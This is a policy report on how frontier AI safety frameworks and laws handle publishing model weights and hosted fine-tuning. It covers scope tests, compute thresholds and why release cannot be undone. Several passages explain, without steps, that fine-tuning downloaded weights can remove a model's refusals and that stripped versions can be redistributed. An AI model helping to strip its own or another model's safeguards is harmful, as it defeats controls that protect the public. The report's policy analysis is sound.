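# How frontier AI safety frameworks govern the release of model weights and fine-tuning access

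## Release forms, and the documents that govern them

A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which a company that builds the most advanced AI models states which dangerous abilities it tests for, what level of each it considers too high, and what it will do when a model reaches that level. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with a framework, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. The European Union has since issued a Code of Practice on the same subject, and California has passed a statute.

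These documents affect, among other things, how a company lets other people use a model. The company can keep the model on its own servers and sell access, or publish it as a file for anyone to download. Many safeguards against misuse work only while the model stays on the company's servers, so a rule that suits a hosted model may achieve little for a published one. The frameworks vary a good deal in how far they address this problem.

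### What a downloader gets

A language model consists of a fairly short program and a very large set of numbers called weights. The program turns a user's text into numbers and combines them with the weights through a long series of multiplications and additions to produce the next piece of text. Training, which is slow and expensive, sets the weights. The trained weights are stored in ordinary computer files, and anyone who has those files and owns or rents suitable hardware can run the model.

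A customer of a hosted service sends text to the developer's servers and gets text back, without ever receiving the model's weights. The developer can put safeguards at every point in that exchange. Meta's current framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, mentions classifiers that scan inputs and outputs, strict rate limits, abuse monitoring, identity controls and logging. The developer can also close an account, fix a fault for all users at once, or withdraw the model.

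None of this reaches a person who has downloaded the weights, who runs the model unwatched and can pass copies on. The safeguard that remains is the model's own training to refuse certain requests, such as a request for help with a chemical weapon. But the tendency to refuse is encoded in the weights, which the holder can change. The usual method is fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Companies use it to make a general model good at a task such as legal drafting. The same procedure can remove refusals or teach skills that the developer left out, and it takes far less data and computing power than the original training.

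### The ladder of release forms

Developers can release a model in several ways that fall between keeping it internal and publishing its weights online. Each step down this table gives outsiders more access and reduces the developer's control.

| Release form | Who can use the model | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's staff | Control everything |
| Limited partners | A few vetted outsiders | Choose each user and end the access |
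| Hosted access | Anyone with an account | Filter, log, ban users, repair or withdraw the model |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Customers who also train their own variant on the developer's servers | All of the above, and inspect the training data and test the variant |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the files | Set licence terms, give advice, publish a newer model |

Hosted fine-tuning is an awkward case because it combines features of closed and open release. The customer uploads examples, the developer trains a private variant of the model on them, and the customer uses that variant through the ordinary interface. The developer keeps the weights, so it can still apply its filters and cut the customer off. But the customer can now alter the model's behaviour by training, which is the ability that makes open weights hard to govern. Testing whether clever prompts get past a model's refusals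 does not measure what a customer could change through fine-tuning.

Meta's list of release forms has grown from three to five. Version 1.1 of its *Frontier AI Framework* (Meta, 2025) listed internal deployment, limited release and full release as the kinds of planned release, without distinguishing products on Meta's servers from downloadable models. The 2026 framework lists internal deployment, limited deployment to vetted outsiders, controlled deployment to a small percentage of product users before a wide launch, closed release in Meta's products, and open release of the weights. Hosted fine-tuning is not one of the five. In its testing rules, Meta groups it with open weights and assumes, for both, an adversary who can continue the model's training.

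"Open weights" and "open source" mean different things, although companies often use the second term for the first. Open-source software comes with its source code, under a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and share it. Since 2024, the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition, has asked for more from open-source AI: the weights, the code that trained and runs the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build something similar. Many downloadable models don't meet this definition. Meta released its Llama models under its own licence, which required the largest technology companies to ask for permission, and did not publish the training data. It still describes releasing its models as "open sourcing" them.

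The distinction between open-weight and open-source models matters little for misuse, since a person who wants to remove refusals needs the weights but not the training data. It matters more in law. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the EU Code's documentation duties do not apply to free and open-source models unless they pose "systemic risk", the EU's term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models.

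### How a safety framework works

Most frameworks move from a threat scenario to a test, then to a threshold, and then to a required action. Meta's 2026 rules on cyberattacks are a fairly concrete example.

Meta starts from an outcome it wants to prevent, in this case an AI system making it easier or cheaper to carry out a cyberattack that causes large-scale casualties or significant financial loss. In the threat scenario, an attacker breaks into an organisation with typical defences, for instance to hold it to ransom, and the model contributes substantially. Testing begins with simple "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver exploits a weakness in a computer system to find a hidden string of text. The model gets ten attempts at each. If its success rate stays below 75% in every category, Meta rates it "moderate or lower" and need not test further. Otherwise, Meta provisionally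 rates it "high" risk and holds back the planned deployment until it has run harder tests. One result that would confirm the rating is a complete break-in on a realistic corporate network of several machines without setting off any alarm from the standard defences. Meta may then deploy the model only with safeguards that bring the risk back down to "moderate or lower".

Each link leaves room for judgement. Meta chose the scenarios, the 75% figure and the harder tests, and its own officers assign the rating. The result also depends on how hard testers try to bring out the model's capabilities, which is called elicitation. OpenAI's 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for regulators, treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use. This weakness is greater for open weights, because outsiders can keep improving a downloaded model for years.

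### Where the practice came from

METR first proposed "responsible scaling policies", under which developers tie the growth of their models to safety measures agreed in advance. Anthropic adopted the name for its policy of September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Google DeepMind was third, in May 2024, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the company's latest update.

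The practice spread to the rest of the industry days later, when sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. The British and South Korean governments had arranged these voluntary commitments. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to name the thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. Meta published its 2025 framework on 3 February, a week before the Paris summit, and refers to the commitments in the opening lines. Google DeepMind published the second version of its framework a day after Meta.

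### The documents and their dates

The texts change often, and a statement about "Meta's framework" or "Anthropic's policy" means little without a version.

- Meta published the *Frontier AI Framework* on 3 February 2025. Sources disagree about version 1.1. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, gives it the same date as the original, while Meta's change log has no entry for it. Version 2 bears the date 7 April 2026 and the new title *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. It adds loss of control as a risk area and rewrites the thresholds. In the announcement a day later, Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), the company said that its standards apply to open models, to controlled access through a programming interface, and to closed models alike. Meta promises a review at least once a year.
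- OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is version 2, of 15 April 2025. OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the document, but was still applying it on 1 September, when, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, it placed a model at the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity for the first time. The separate *Frontier Governance Framework* dates from 28 May 2026.
- Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is version 3.1, of 17 April 2026. Earlier versions appeared in May 2024, February 2025 and September 2025.
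- Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July 2026, less than five months after version 3.0.
- The European Commission released the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last of these is the counterpart of the companies' frameworks.

### What binds whom

The frameworks are commitments that the companies themselves can revise. Anthropic (2026), introducing version 3.0 of its policy, still calls it a "voluntary framework". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) covered OpenAI's August 2026 announcement and reported that the company was revising its main safety document because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds in it. A threshold is a weak constraint if the company revises it just as a model reaches it. However,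 Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI also paused about two weeks of training, put its largest training run on hold, and made a new form of monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, which requires roughly 20% more computing.

The AI Act is the binding text in the EU. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, explains how the Act and the Code fit together. Article 53 imposes transparency and copyright duties on providers of general-purpose models. Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk, a class that currently starts at 10^25 arithmetic operations of training: to evaluate the model, to assess and mitigate its systemic risks, to track and report serious incidents, and to keep the model secure. The Act gives little detail on how to meet these duties, so the Code provides it.

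Signing the Code is voluntary. A company that signs and adheres to it gets what CSET calls a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators accept adherence as showing that it complies with the Act. In return, the company must write its own safety framework, complete it at least two weeks before a model goes on the market, and send an unredacted copy within five business days to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body. It may go ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable under criteria that it chose itself and fixed in advance. CSET sees a benefit in fixing the criteria early, because a developer can no longer adjust its tolerance for risk just before a launch.

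OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral signed the Code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta declined, so it doesn't have to follow the Code's procedures, but it is still bound by Article 55 and must show compliance in some other way. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025 for new models, and providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring older ones into line. The Commission had no enforcement powers for the first year. Under the Act's timetable, 2 August 2026 was the date from which it could demand information, require access to a model or order a recall, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

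California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies in full to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models take more than 10^26 operations to train. These developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, so the commitments in the framework are enforceable to that extent. But developers set their own thresholds, and they can change the framework as long as they publish the new text and their reasons within 30 days. If a developer's framework doesn't mention open weights, the duty to follow it adds no requirements for them.

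The document a company designates as its framework also affects which commitments it is legally bound to follow. OpenAI names the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under the Californian law and as the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. The *Preparedness Framework* remains "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond legal requirements (OpenAI, 2026). Those further practices are OpenAI's own policy, while the Californian duty of compliance applies to the *Frontier Governance Framework*.

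## Which frameworks mention open weights, and which models they cover

A company can comply fully with its safety framework when it publishes a model's weights, even if the framework doesn't affect that decision. This happens when the framework doesn't distinguish open-weight releases from other launches, or when its definitions exclude the model. Meta has revised its wording on both points. OpenAI covers the subject in two documents, and the EU Code takes its main terms from the AI Act.

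### Meta's categories

Meta's 2025 framework contains two slightly different lists of release categories. The passage on test planning lists internal deployment, limited release and full release. The glossary replaces internal deployment with "closed deployment", which covers both internal use and Meta's own products. A limited release goes to a limited set of trusted partners. A full release means "releasing externally for open research and development", and it can involve either the raw model or a version with further training. The glossary therefore separates a chatbot on Meta's servers from a downloadable model, but the list in the test-planning passage does not. Neither list contains the word "weights" or has an obvious place for an API that any paying company can use.

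The 2026 framework is clearer because Meta defines open release, one of its five deployment types, as releasing weights externally. Meta records the planned deployment type early, along with the capabilities it expects. The type determines which attackers testers must consider. For each closed or open release, Meta promises a public "preparedness report" covering its tests, safeguards and reasons for going ahead. For internal use, it promises regular risk assessments, with summaries for the authorities "as appropriate".

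Meta also considers how risks vary with the type of deployment. It expects cyberattacks and chemical or biological attacks to come mostly from hostile use of closed or open-weight deployments, but thinks loss of control may be about equally likely under any type of deployment, including internal use. On that view, keeping the weights private does much less to prevent loss of control than to prevent misuse.

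The new version also supports open release less strongly. It drops Meta's 2025 statement that "we intend to continue to openly release models to the ecosystem". Meta still counts sharing weights among the benefits of openness, but adds that it will share them in line with the framework's processes. A research aim that covered monitoring "open source AI models" after release now covers monitoring models in general. Neither version obliges Meta to publish any particular model.

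### OpenAI's two documents

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework briefly mentions releasing weights three times. One mention is in the scope rule, which gives "enabling finetuning, releasing weights" as examples of changes that can bring an existing model back under review. Another is in the testing rule, which calls for more effort from testers when outsiders will have more access.

The remaining mention is in an appendix of illustrative safeguards, where OpenAI suggests that access conditions such as rate limits, fine-tuning access and the release of weights could vary by user. The entry supports a claim of "trust-based access", meaning that the people who get the model will not misuse it. That reasoning suits a transfer of weights to a vetted partner but hardly suits a public download, because the developer doesn't choose who downloads them.

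OpenAI's framework does not define an open-weight release, set out a separate approval procedure for one, or specify a capability level above which OpenAI would keep weights private. Its general rule on safeguards covers models with published weights as it does any other model, and whoever applies the rule must work out what difference publishing the weights makes.

OpenAI's newer Frontier Governance Framework has no clause on publishing weights. In it, OpenAI commits to choosing safeguards "taking into account the model's release and distribution strategy", a phrase from the EU Code. The document mentions weights only in the context of protecting unreleased ones from theft.

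The document California can enforce is therefore the one without a clause on open weights. That document summarises a fuller text, in which European regulators may see more detail.

### The terms of the EU Code

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets a rule for deciding whether to go ahead with a model's development, use and "making available on the market". The last term comes from the AI Act, which defines it as supplying a model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether for payment or free of charge. The Act's recitals give direct download as an example, alongside programming interfaces. The rule therefore covers free downloads of weights as well as paid services, provided that the company publishes the weights as part of its business.

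The Code covers the form of release through the term "release and distribution strategy". Signatories must choose safeguards that suit this strategy and withstand pressure such as fine-tuning attacks. A provider that planned to publish weights and relied on a filter running on its own servers would have trouble meeting this requirement. An appendix lists both release and distribution strategies and "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" among the possible sources of systemic risk.

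The Code also refers directly to models whose parameters (weights) are "publicly available for download". The phrase appears in five places, and withholding the weights is a safeguard in only one of them. There the Code gives examples of staged access, such as limiting an API to vetted users or "not making the model parameters publicly available for download initially". Because these are examples, a signatory may choose something else, and the word "initially" implies that the weights could be published later.

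In the other four places, publication mostly reduces what a provider has to do. The duty to protect weights from theft ends once the provider has published them. It also doesn't apply to a model if somebody else has already published the weights of a more capable one. Publication is an accepted way of giving independent evaluators access to a model. The Code also suggests that providers monitor features outsiders cannot see, and its example is the hidden reasoning of models whose weights are private. Each of these provisions makes sense on its own, but the Code has no matching list of extra steps that a provider must take before it publishes weights.

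The wording is better than "open source" in one way, because it depends on whether people can download the weights, whatever the licence. A restrictive licence does not make a model harder to download, and its terms will not deter an attacker.

| Text | Is open-weight release a separate choice? | Wording in brief |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2025 framework | Yes, as "full release" | External release for open research and development; weights absent from the definition |
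| Meta, 2026 framework | Yes, as "open release" | Releasing weights externally; named again in the rules on tests and reports |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | In examples only | "Releasing weights" may trigger a new review; more testing if weights will go out |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | No | No clause; safeguards take account of "release and distribution strategy" |
| European Commission, the Code | In part | One decision rule for all forms; delaying public download is an optional safeguard |

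### Capability as the test of scope

A framework's clause on open weights applies only to models within the framework's scope. Meta's 2025 framework defined that scope by comparison with other models, but did so inconsistently. Its opening section covers forthcoming models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced ones, while its glossary covers only those that "exceed" them. The definitions therefore differ on whether to include a model that only matches the most advanced ones, which a developer trying to catch up is likely to produce. Meta quoted the narrower definition when it described the old scope in its 2026 change log.

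Even the broader version can miss dangerous models, because it covers only those that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day, and that threshold rises as models improve. Suppose the leading hosted models become able to give serious help with a biological weapon, and their developers put filters around them. A year later, another company trains a model with the same ability, but the leading models have improved since then. A framework with this scope would not apply to the new model. If the company publishes the weights, the same dangerous ability becomes available without the filters.

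The 2026 definition closes much of this gap. It covers a new or substantially modified general-purpose model that is reasonably likely to be more capable, in any one of Meta's risk areas, than "our existing models or the most advanced models". On a natural reading, exceeding either group is enough, so a new flagship that outperformed Meta's previous one would count even if competitors had better models. A further clause covers any model likely to equal or surpass one that Meta has already found able to contribute substantially to a catastrophe if it lacks safeguards. This clause has no effect until Meta makes such a finding, but after that, later models at that level stay in scope even as the frontier advances.

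OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines its scope by deployment instead of by model. It applies to any new or updated deployment that has "a plausible chance of reaching a ..." and whose risks are not already addressed by an existing Safeguards Report, which describes how a deployment could lead to severe harm and gives evidence that OpenAI's protections work. Suppose OpenAI has judged a hosted model acceptable because it monitors traffic and bans abusive accounts. Neither protection would work on published weights, so OpenAI would have to review the model again before releasing them, even if the weights had not changed.

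That suits open weights better than a definition based on the model alone, because the form of release can itself trigger the rules. It also gives OpenAI considerable discretion, since the company decides whether a model has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold, and its internal Safety Advisory Group makes the final decision on coverage in doubtful cases. Smaller versions of a model that OpenAI has already found to be below its "High" level ordinarily need no further safety measures, unless there is reason to suspect a significant jump in capability.

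### Compute as the test of scope

Laws tend to use a number instead, usually the amount of arithmetic in a training run, which a developer can estimate before the run starts. This is counted in operations, each a single addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb multiplies the number of weights in use for each token, or fragment of text, by the number of tokens in the training data, and then by six. DeepSeek's V3 model of December 2024 uses 37 billion of its weights for any one token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives an estimate of about 3.3×10^24 operations.

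Under the AI Act, exceeding the threshold of 10^25 operations creates a presumption of systemic risk, which the provider can challenge. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, including its capabilities. California's threshold of 10^26 has no alternative test based on capability. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework follows both legal definitions, so the lower threshold applies to models on the EU market, but OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework "does not depend on specific legal compute thresholds".

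Meta also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations, but its framework covers any model that meets either this threshold or its capability test. The count includes fine-tuning and other later training as well as the original run.

The chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter were concerned that the EU's 10^25 threshold would cover too many models. In a statement published with the European Commission's final text, they said they had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers, but cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. They read the legal definition as mainly about risk specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. They urged the Commission to raise the threshold, consider measures other than computing power, or give providers a quick way to contest the presumption. Each of these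 changes would narrow the rules to frontier models, but would also bring back the gap in Meta's 2025 scope, since a downloadable model somewhat behind the leaders could fall outside the rules.

The 10^25 threshold matters more for open models than for closed ones because the Act exempts free and open-source models below it from some duties. Their providers need not draw up technical documentation for the authorities or an information package for companies that build on the model, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. To qualify, a provider must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets people use, change and share the model. Llama's licence seems to conflict with that condition because it restricts the largest technology companies.

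The EU exemption for open models covers only smaller models, below the systemic-risk threshold. Above it, a provider must supply the documentation and meet the four duties for models with systemic risk, whether or not it releases the weights.

### Three open models under each rule

Suppose three downloadable models took 5×10^24, 3×10^25 and 2×10^26 operations to train. Each has a true open-source licence and is available in the EU. When checking whether a company's framework covers these models, suppose also that the company made them.

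| Rule | 5×10^24 | 3×10^25 | 2×10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's 2025 framework | Depends on capability | Depends on capability | Depends on capability |
| Meta's 2026 framework | Depends on capability | Depends on capability | Covered |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Depends on capability and release form | Depends on capability and release form | Depends on capability and release form |
| AI Act | No presumption of systemic risk; exemption applies | Presumed systemic risk; no exemption | Presumed systemic risk; no exemption |
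| California's law | Not covered | Not covered | Covered; full duties above $500 million in revenue |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Not covered | Covered through EU law | Covered through both laws |

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published in July 2024, is a real example of the middle column. Meta reported that training it took 3.8×10^25 operations. That is well above the threshold for the European presumption and well below the one in the Californian definition, so the same model can carry heavy duties under European law and none under the Californian law. Because Meta released it before the European duties began, the company has until August 2027 to bring the model into compliance.

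The hardest cases are in the cells marked "depends". For example, if very efficient training made the smallest model as good as the best in the world, Meta's 2025 framework would cover it according to the opening section but exclude it according to the glossary. The 2026 framework would cover it if it were likely to outperform Meta's earlier models in a risk area. California's law would not cover it, and the EU's systemic-risk duties would apply only if the Commission designated it.

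If the largest model turned out to be well behind its rivals, Meta's 2025 framework would not cover it. The 2026 framework would require tests, which the model might pass easily, and its European provider could ask the Commission to lift the presumption. In this case, a compute rule leads to some unnecessary testing. Missing the small, strong model is worse, because later designation cannot recall weights that have already been released.

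DeepSeek trained V3 with less than a tenth of the operations that Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B, and V3 did at least as well on most standard tests. As training methods improve, a developer could publish a leading model without using enough computation to meet California's definition. Meta's capability test would cover such a model only if Meta had made it. The European threshold is low enough to cover more of these models, though not V3, but it also covers the many models that worried the Code's chairs.

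### Developers without a published framework

A company's framework binds only that company. Several of the leading publishers of open weights are Chinese, but METR's comparison of twelve developers includes no Chinese companies. Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, promised to publish a framework when it signed the Seoul commitments. The French developer Mistral, which is also missing from METR's comparison, made the same promise. Mistral has since signed the EU Code, which requires a framework for any model with systemic risk. The public may still see little of Mistral's framework, because the European Commission's text calls for a published summary only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks.

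In December 2024, seventeen Chinese AI companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed a set of AI Safety Commitments under a Chinese industry alliance. They promised to test their models for severe dangers, set up safety teams and be more open about what their models can do. These commitments have similar aims to the Seoul commitments, but they concern company procedures and do not require a company to name a capability level at which it would withhold a model.

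For these developers, the AI Act is the most concrete of the rules compared here. It applies to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Whether it imposes many obligations again depends on the threshold of 10^25 training operations. By the rule of thumb, Moonshot's Kimi K2 of July 2025, which uses 32 billion weights per token and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, took about 3×10^24 operations. Alibaba's largest Qwen3 model of April 2025, which uses 22 billion weights per token and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, took about 4.8×10^24. Both totals are in the same range as DeepSeek V3's and less than half the EU threshold.

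These models save computing power by using only a fraction of their weights for each token, so they can be far more capable than one would expect of models below the threshold. Their successors may have crossed it. Open-source models below the threshold are exempt from the documentation duties and from the duty to appoint a representative in the EU. A Chinese company whose open-source model crosses the threshold loses both exemptions and must meet the same systemic-risk duties as Meta.

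## Why publishing weights cannot be undone, and what the rules make of it

A company that hosts a model can publish its weights at any time but cannot take them back afterward. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls open release "one-directional". The framework is joint work by Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and Z.ai, a company that publishes weights itself.

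### Irreversible releases and irreversible harms

A release is irreversible if the developer cannot take back the access it has given, and a harm is irreversible if nobody can repair the damage. Either can occur without the other. If a customer of a hosted service used a model to help start an epidemic, the developer could switch the model off within the hour, but the epidemic would continue. If a published model turned out to write insecure code, programmers could repair most of the code, but the faulty weights would stay in circulation.

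In both versions of its framework, Meta covers an outcome only if it meets four criteria. One is that the outcome must be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people feel the catastrophic effects at once or that no feasible measure can stop them from following. Meta does not state in the main text of either version that publication itself cannot be reversed. The closest it came in 2025 was to list "staged release to prepare the external ecosystem" as a possible safeguard, which implies that the outside world may need time to get ready. The 2026 framework drops that item.

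Meta's criterion has the odd effect of excluding many of the cases in which an irreversible release would matter most. The ability to withdraw a model is most useful against harm that builds up slowly, because the developer has time to notice and act, and least useful against a single sudden catastrophe. Yet Meta leaves harms that unfold gradually, or that people can partly repair, to other company processes. Large-scale fraud is an exception, since Meta's framework covers it even though the victims would be harmed one at a time.

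### The argument by premises

The case for treating open release more cautiously than hosted access has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody can recall the copies of published weights.
2. The developer's monitoring, account bans and later fixes no longer reach those copies.
3. People go on finding ways to get more out of a model after its release.
4. A developer that underestimated the danger therefore cannot correct the mistake, so it should leave a wider margin of safety before publishing than before hosting.

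A developer has no reliable way to recall copies of published weights. Platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face can remove a model, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review published by the British government, counts this as a significant barrier for casual misusers. But a determined person can still get the weights from someone who stored them or uploaded them elsewhere. There can be many copies, since OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b alone has more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). Licences give the developer little control over how people use the weights. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, cite the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence prohibited.

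A developer that publishes weights loses its controls only over the copies people download. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that a download ends a host's powers "with respect to that copy". A company that also runs the model as a service keeps its controls over the service, and it can publish a corrected version. The developer can't make users install the correction. Honest users have a reason to do so, but an attacker will keep the old version if it is more useful, so later fixes work better against accidents than against misuse.

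Hosted weights can also be stolen. A thief could use them as freely as someone who downloads published weights, and closed models are more capable on average. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports no confirmed public case of stolen weights as of December 2025, but it cites research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the best-resourced attackers. Hosting is still safer than publication, because a company can reduce the risk of theft by spending more on security, whereas publication makes the loss of control certain. A thief may also prefer to keep valuable weights private, which would limit the number of people who can misuse them.

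The premise about later improvement rests on users' ability to connect a model to search tools or other models, build software that lets it act as an agent, or train it further. Tse and colleagues distinguish four kinds of user, from ordinary people who rely on ready-made tools to organisations with resources comparable to a developer's. These groups affect one another. For example, a skilled team can strip out a model's refusals and upload the result, which ordinary users can then run without any special skill. Nobody can recall that modified version either. Users of hosted models also find better prompts and tools, but the host can respond to what they find.

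The danger can also fall over time as newer models overtake old ones, though how much depends on the threat. In cybersecurity, defenders with newer tools can find and repair the flaws that an old model can exploit, so the old weights become less useful to an attacker. A model that can guide someone through making a pathogen keeps that ability however many better models appear. It becomes less dangerous only if society improves its defences, such as by screening orders for synthetic DNA. If the newer models can also be downloaded, the old release may add little to the risk, although the pathogen is no harder to make.

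The conclusion depends on only one of two mistakes being reversible. A developer that wrongly keeps safe weights private can publish them next month and lose only a month of benefits, but one that wrongly publishes dangerous weights cannot take them back. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that irreversibility makes every step before release more important. Tse and colleagues go further and argue that a capability that is acceptable in a hosted model may be unacceptable in an open one. They give no figure for the difference and instead recommend an overall judgement that includes how well society could absorb the harm. They also suggest that the thresholds for open models could rise over time if the open community becomes good at identifying threats.

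Hosting does not make harm reversible, however. If the first sign of danger is a successful attack, closing the attacker's account comes too late for the victims, and the host can only prevent further attacks by the same route. When the first attack could be catastrophic, the main advantage of hosting is that filters might stop it.

Supporters of open release also argue that outsiders find flaws sooner when they can study the weights. Independent researchers can check a developer's claims, test the model with the same tools that attackers would use, and run it locally to look for weaknesses in their own systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that wider study makes the discovery of harmful flaws more likely, though not certain. But finding a flaw in published weights does not remove it from existing copies, so much of the benefit goes to the next model. Attackers can also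 study open weights to find weaknesses in similar closed models. A developer can get some of the same scrutiny by giving auditors full access before release, when it can still act on what they find.

### What waiting is worth

Economists call the value of keeping a choice open "option value". To see how it applies to weights, suppose, with invented numbers, that open release is worth 10 units more than hosted access because of the research and new products it makes possible. There is a chance, *p*, that people will later discover a serious danger in the model. If the weights are public by then, the danger causes 400 units of harm. If the developer can cut off access, it causes 40, because some harm occurs before the developer acts.

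Publishing now has an expected value of 10 − 400*p*, and hosting has an expected value of −40*p*. The two are equal when *p* is 10/360, or about 2.8%. If the chance of danger is higher than that, the developer should keep the weights private. At 5%, for example, the model is very probably safe, yet publishing has an expected value of −10 and hosting −2.

This calculation leaves out the fact that a developer that hosts its model can still publish the weights later. Suppose that a year of hosted use would reveal any danger, and that the delay reduces the 10 units to 8. If the developer waits a year and publishes only if it has found no danger, the expected value is 8(1 − *p*) − 40*p*, or 8 − 48*p*. This is better than publishing now if *p* is above 2/352, or about 0.6%. If a year of hosting would reveal only half of the dangers, the threshold is about 1.1%. This second assumption is more realistic,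 because hosted use shows what people can do with prompts but reveals less about what they could do by training the weights.

The objections can be put into numbers by changing the original example, without the option to publish later:

| Change to the example | Hosting is better if the chance of danger is above |
|---|---|
| None | 2.8% |
| If the model is dangerous, a 10% chance that thieves obtain the hosted weights and cause the full cost of 400 | 3.1% |
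| Newer models and better defences halve the cost of a danger in public weights, to 200 | 6.3% |
| Open release is worth 40 more than hosted access | 11% |
| The harm is so sudden that cutting access reduces the cost only from 400 to 360 | 25% |

The result here depends a great deal on whether harm is sudden and barely at all on the possibility of theft. Nobody knows the true values for a real model, and the benefits of openness are especially hard to measure. Two people could accept every premise of the argument and still disagree about a release because one thinks open research is worth four times as much as the other does.

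### The Code before publication

The EU Code contains most of the parts of this argument but does not connect them. In an appendix, the European Commission lists characteristics that can contribute to a systemic risk, and one of them is "difficult or impossible to reverse". As in Meta's frameworks, this describes the harm. Once the risk materialises, the changes it causes are permanent or very hard to repair. The Commission separately lists release and distribution strategies among the sources of risk, but does not mention that one of these strategies is itself irreversible. Tse and colleagues make that connection, and describe the release in almost the same words as the Code uses for the harm.

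The safety margin in Measure 4.1 comes closest to the argument's conclusion. When signatories decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must allow for the uncertainty that capabilities may improve after the assessment, testers may have missed some of what the model can do, and people may get around the safeguards. These problems are worse for public weights, so a signatory that applied the measure faithfully would leave a wider margin before publishing a model's weights than before hosting it. But the Code does not specify how wide the margin should be, and the measure does not mention the form of release.

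Signatories must explain their margin to the AI Office in a Model Report, which sets out a model's risks and safeguards. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, but a company that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith may file an interim version then and send the full report up to 15 business days later. The AI Office could still ask for changes to a hosted model after reading the full report, but an open model's weights might by then have been public for three weeks.

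The report must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which the company's case for going ahead would no longer hold. If one of these conditions arises, the company can restrict access to a hosted model, but it may be able to do very little once the weights are public. It therefore needs to assess before publication how likely each condition is over the whole period in which people might use the weights. Measure 4.2 supports this reading, because it requires signatories to act before proceeding if they can foresee that a risk will soon be unacceptable.

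Staged access under Measure 5.1 fits the option-value argument best, because the developer can learn from a limited release before it publishes the weights. Z.ai staged the release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026, citing the risk of misuse. Tse and colleagues report that vetted security partners tested the model first, that Z.ai then widened access and added a programming interface, and that it published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Özcan and colleagues report that OpenAI also delayed its open-weight model in 2025 because of safety concerns.

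For models that are too risky for general release but valuable to science, Özcan and colleagues suggest allowing only verified researchers to download the weights, as some biomedical databases do with sensitive data. This offers less protection than hosting because every recipient holds a copy. Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week someone had posted them online. Özcan and colleagues also suggest a "sandbox", in which researchers can experiment with a model without receiving the weights. The developer can close a sandbox if something goes wrong.

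### The Code after publication

Under Measure 4.2, signatories must restrict, withdraw or recall a model "as necessary" if its risks are unacceptable. The AI Act defines withdrawing an AI system as preventing its further supply, and recalling it as getting it back from the people who deploy it, taking it out of service or disabling it. A developer can partly withdraw published weights by deleting its own copy and asking platforms to remove others. But it cannot recall copies on other people's computers, even if the Commission uses its power to order a recall.

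The measure also suggests restricting a model by changing its licence, but this affects only people who respect licences. Sometimes the developer cannot change the terms for existing copies. For example, OpenAI released gpt-oss under the Apache 2.0 licence, which irrevocably grants the right to use and modify the model.

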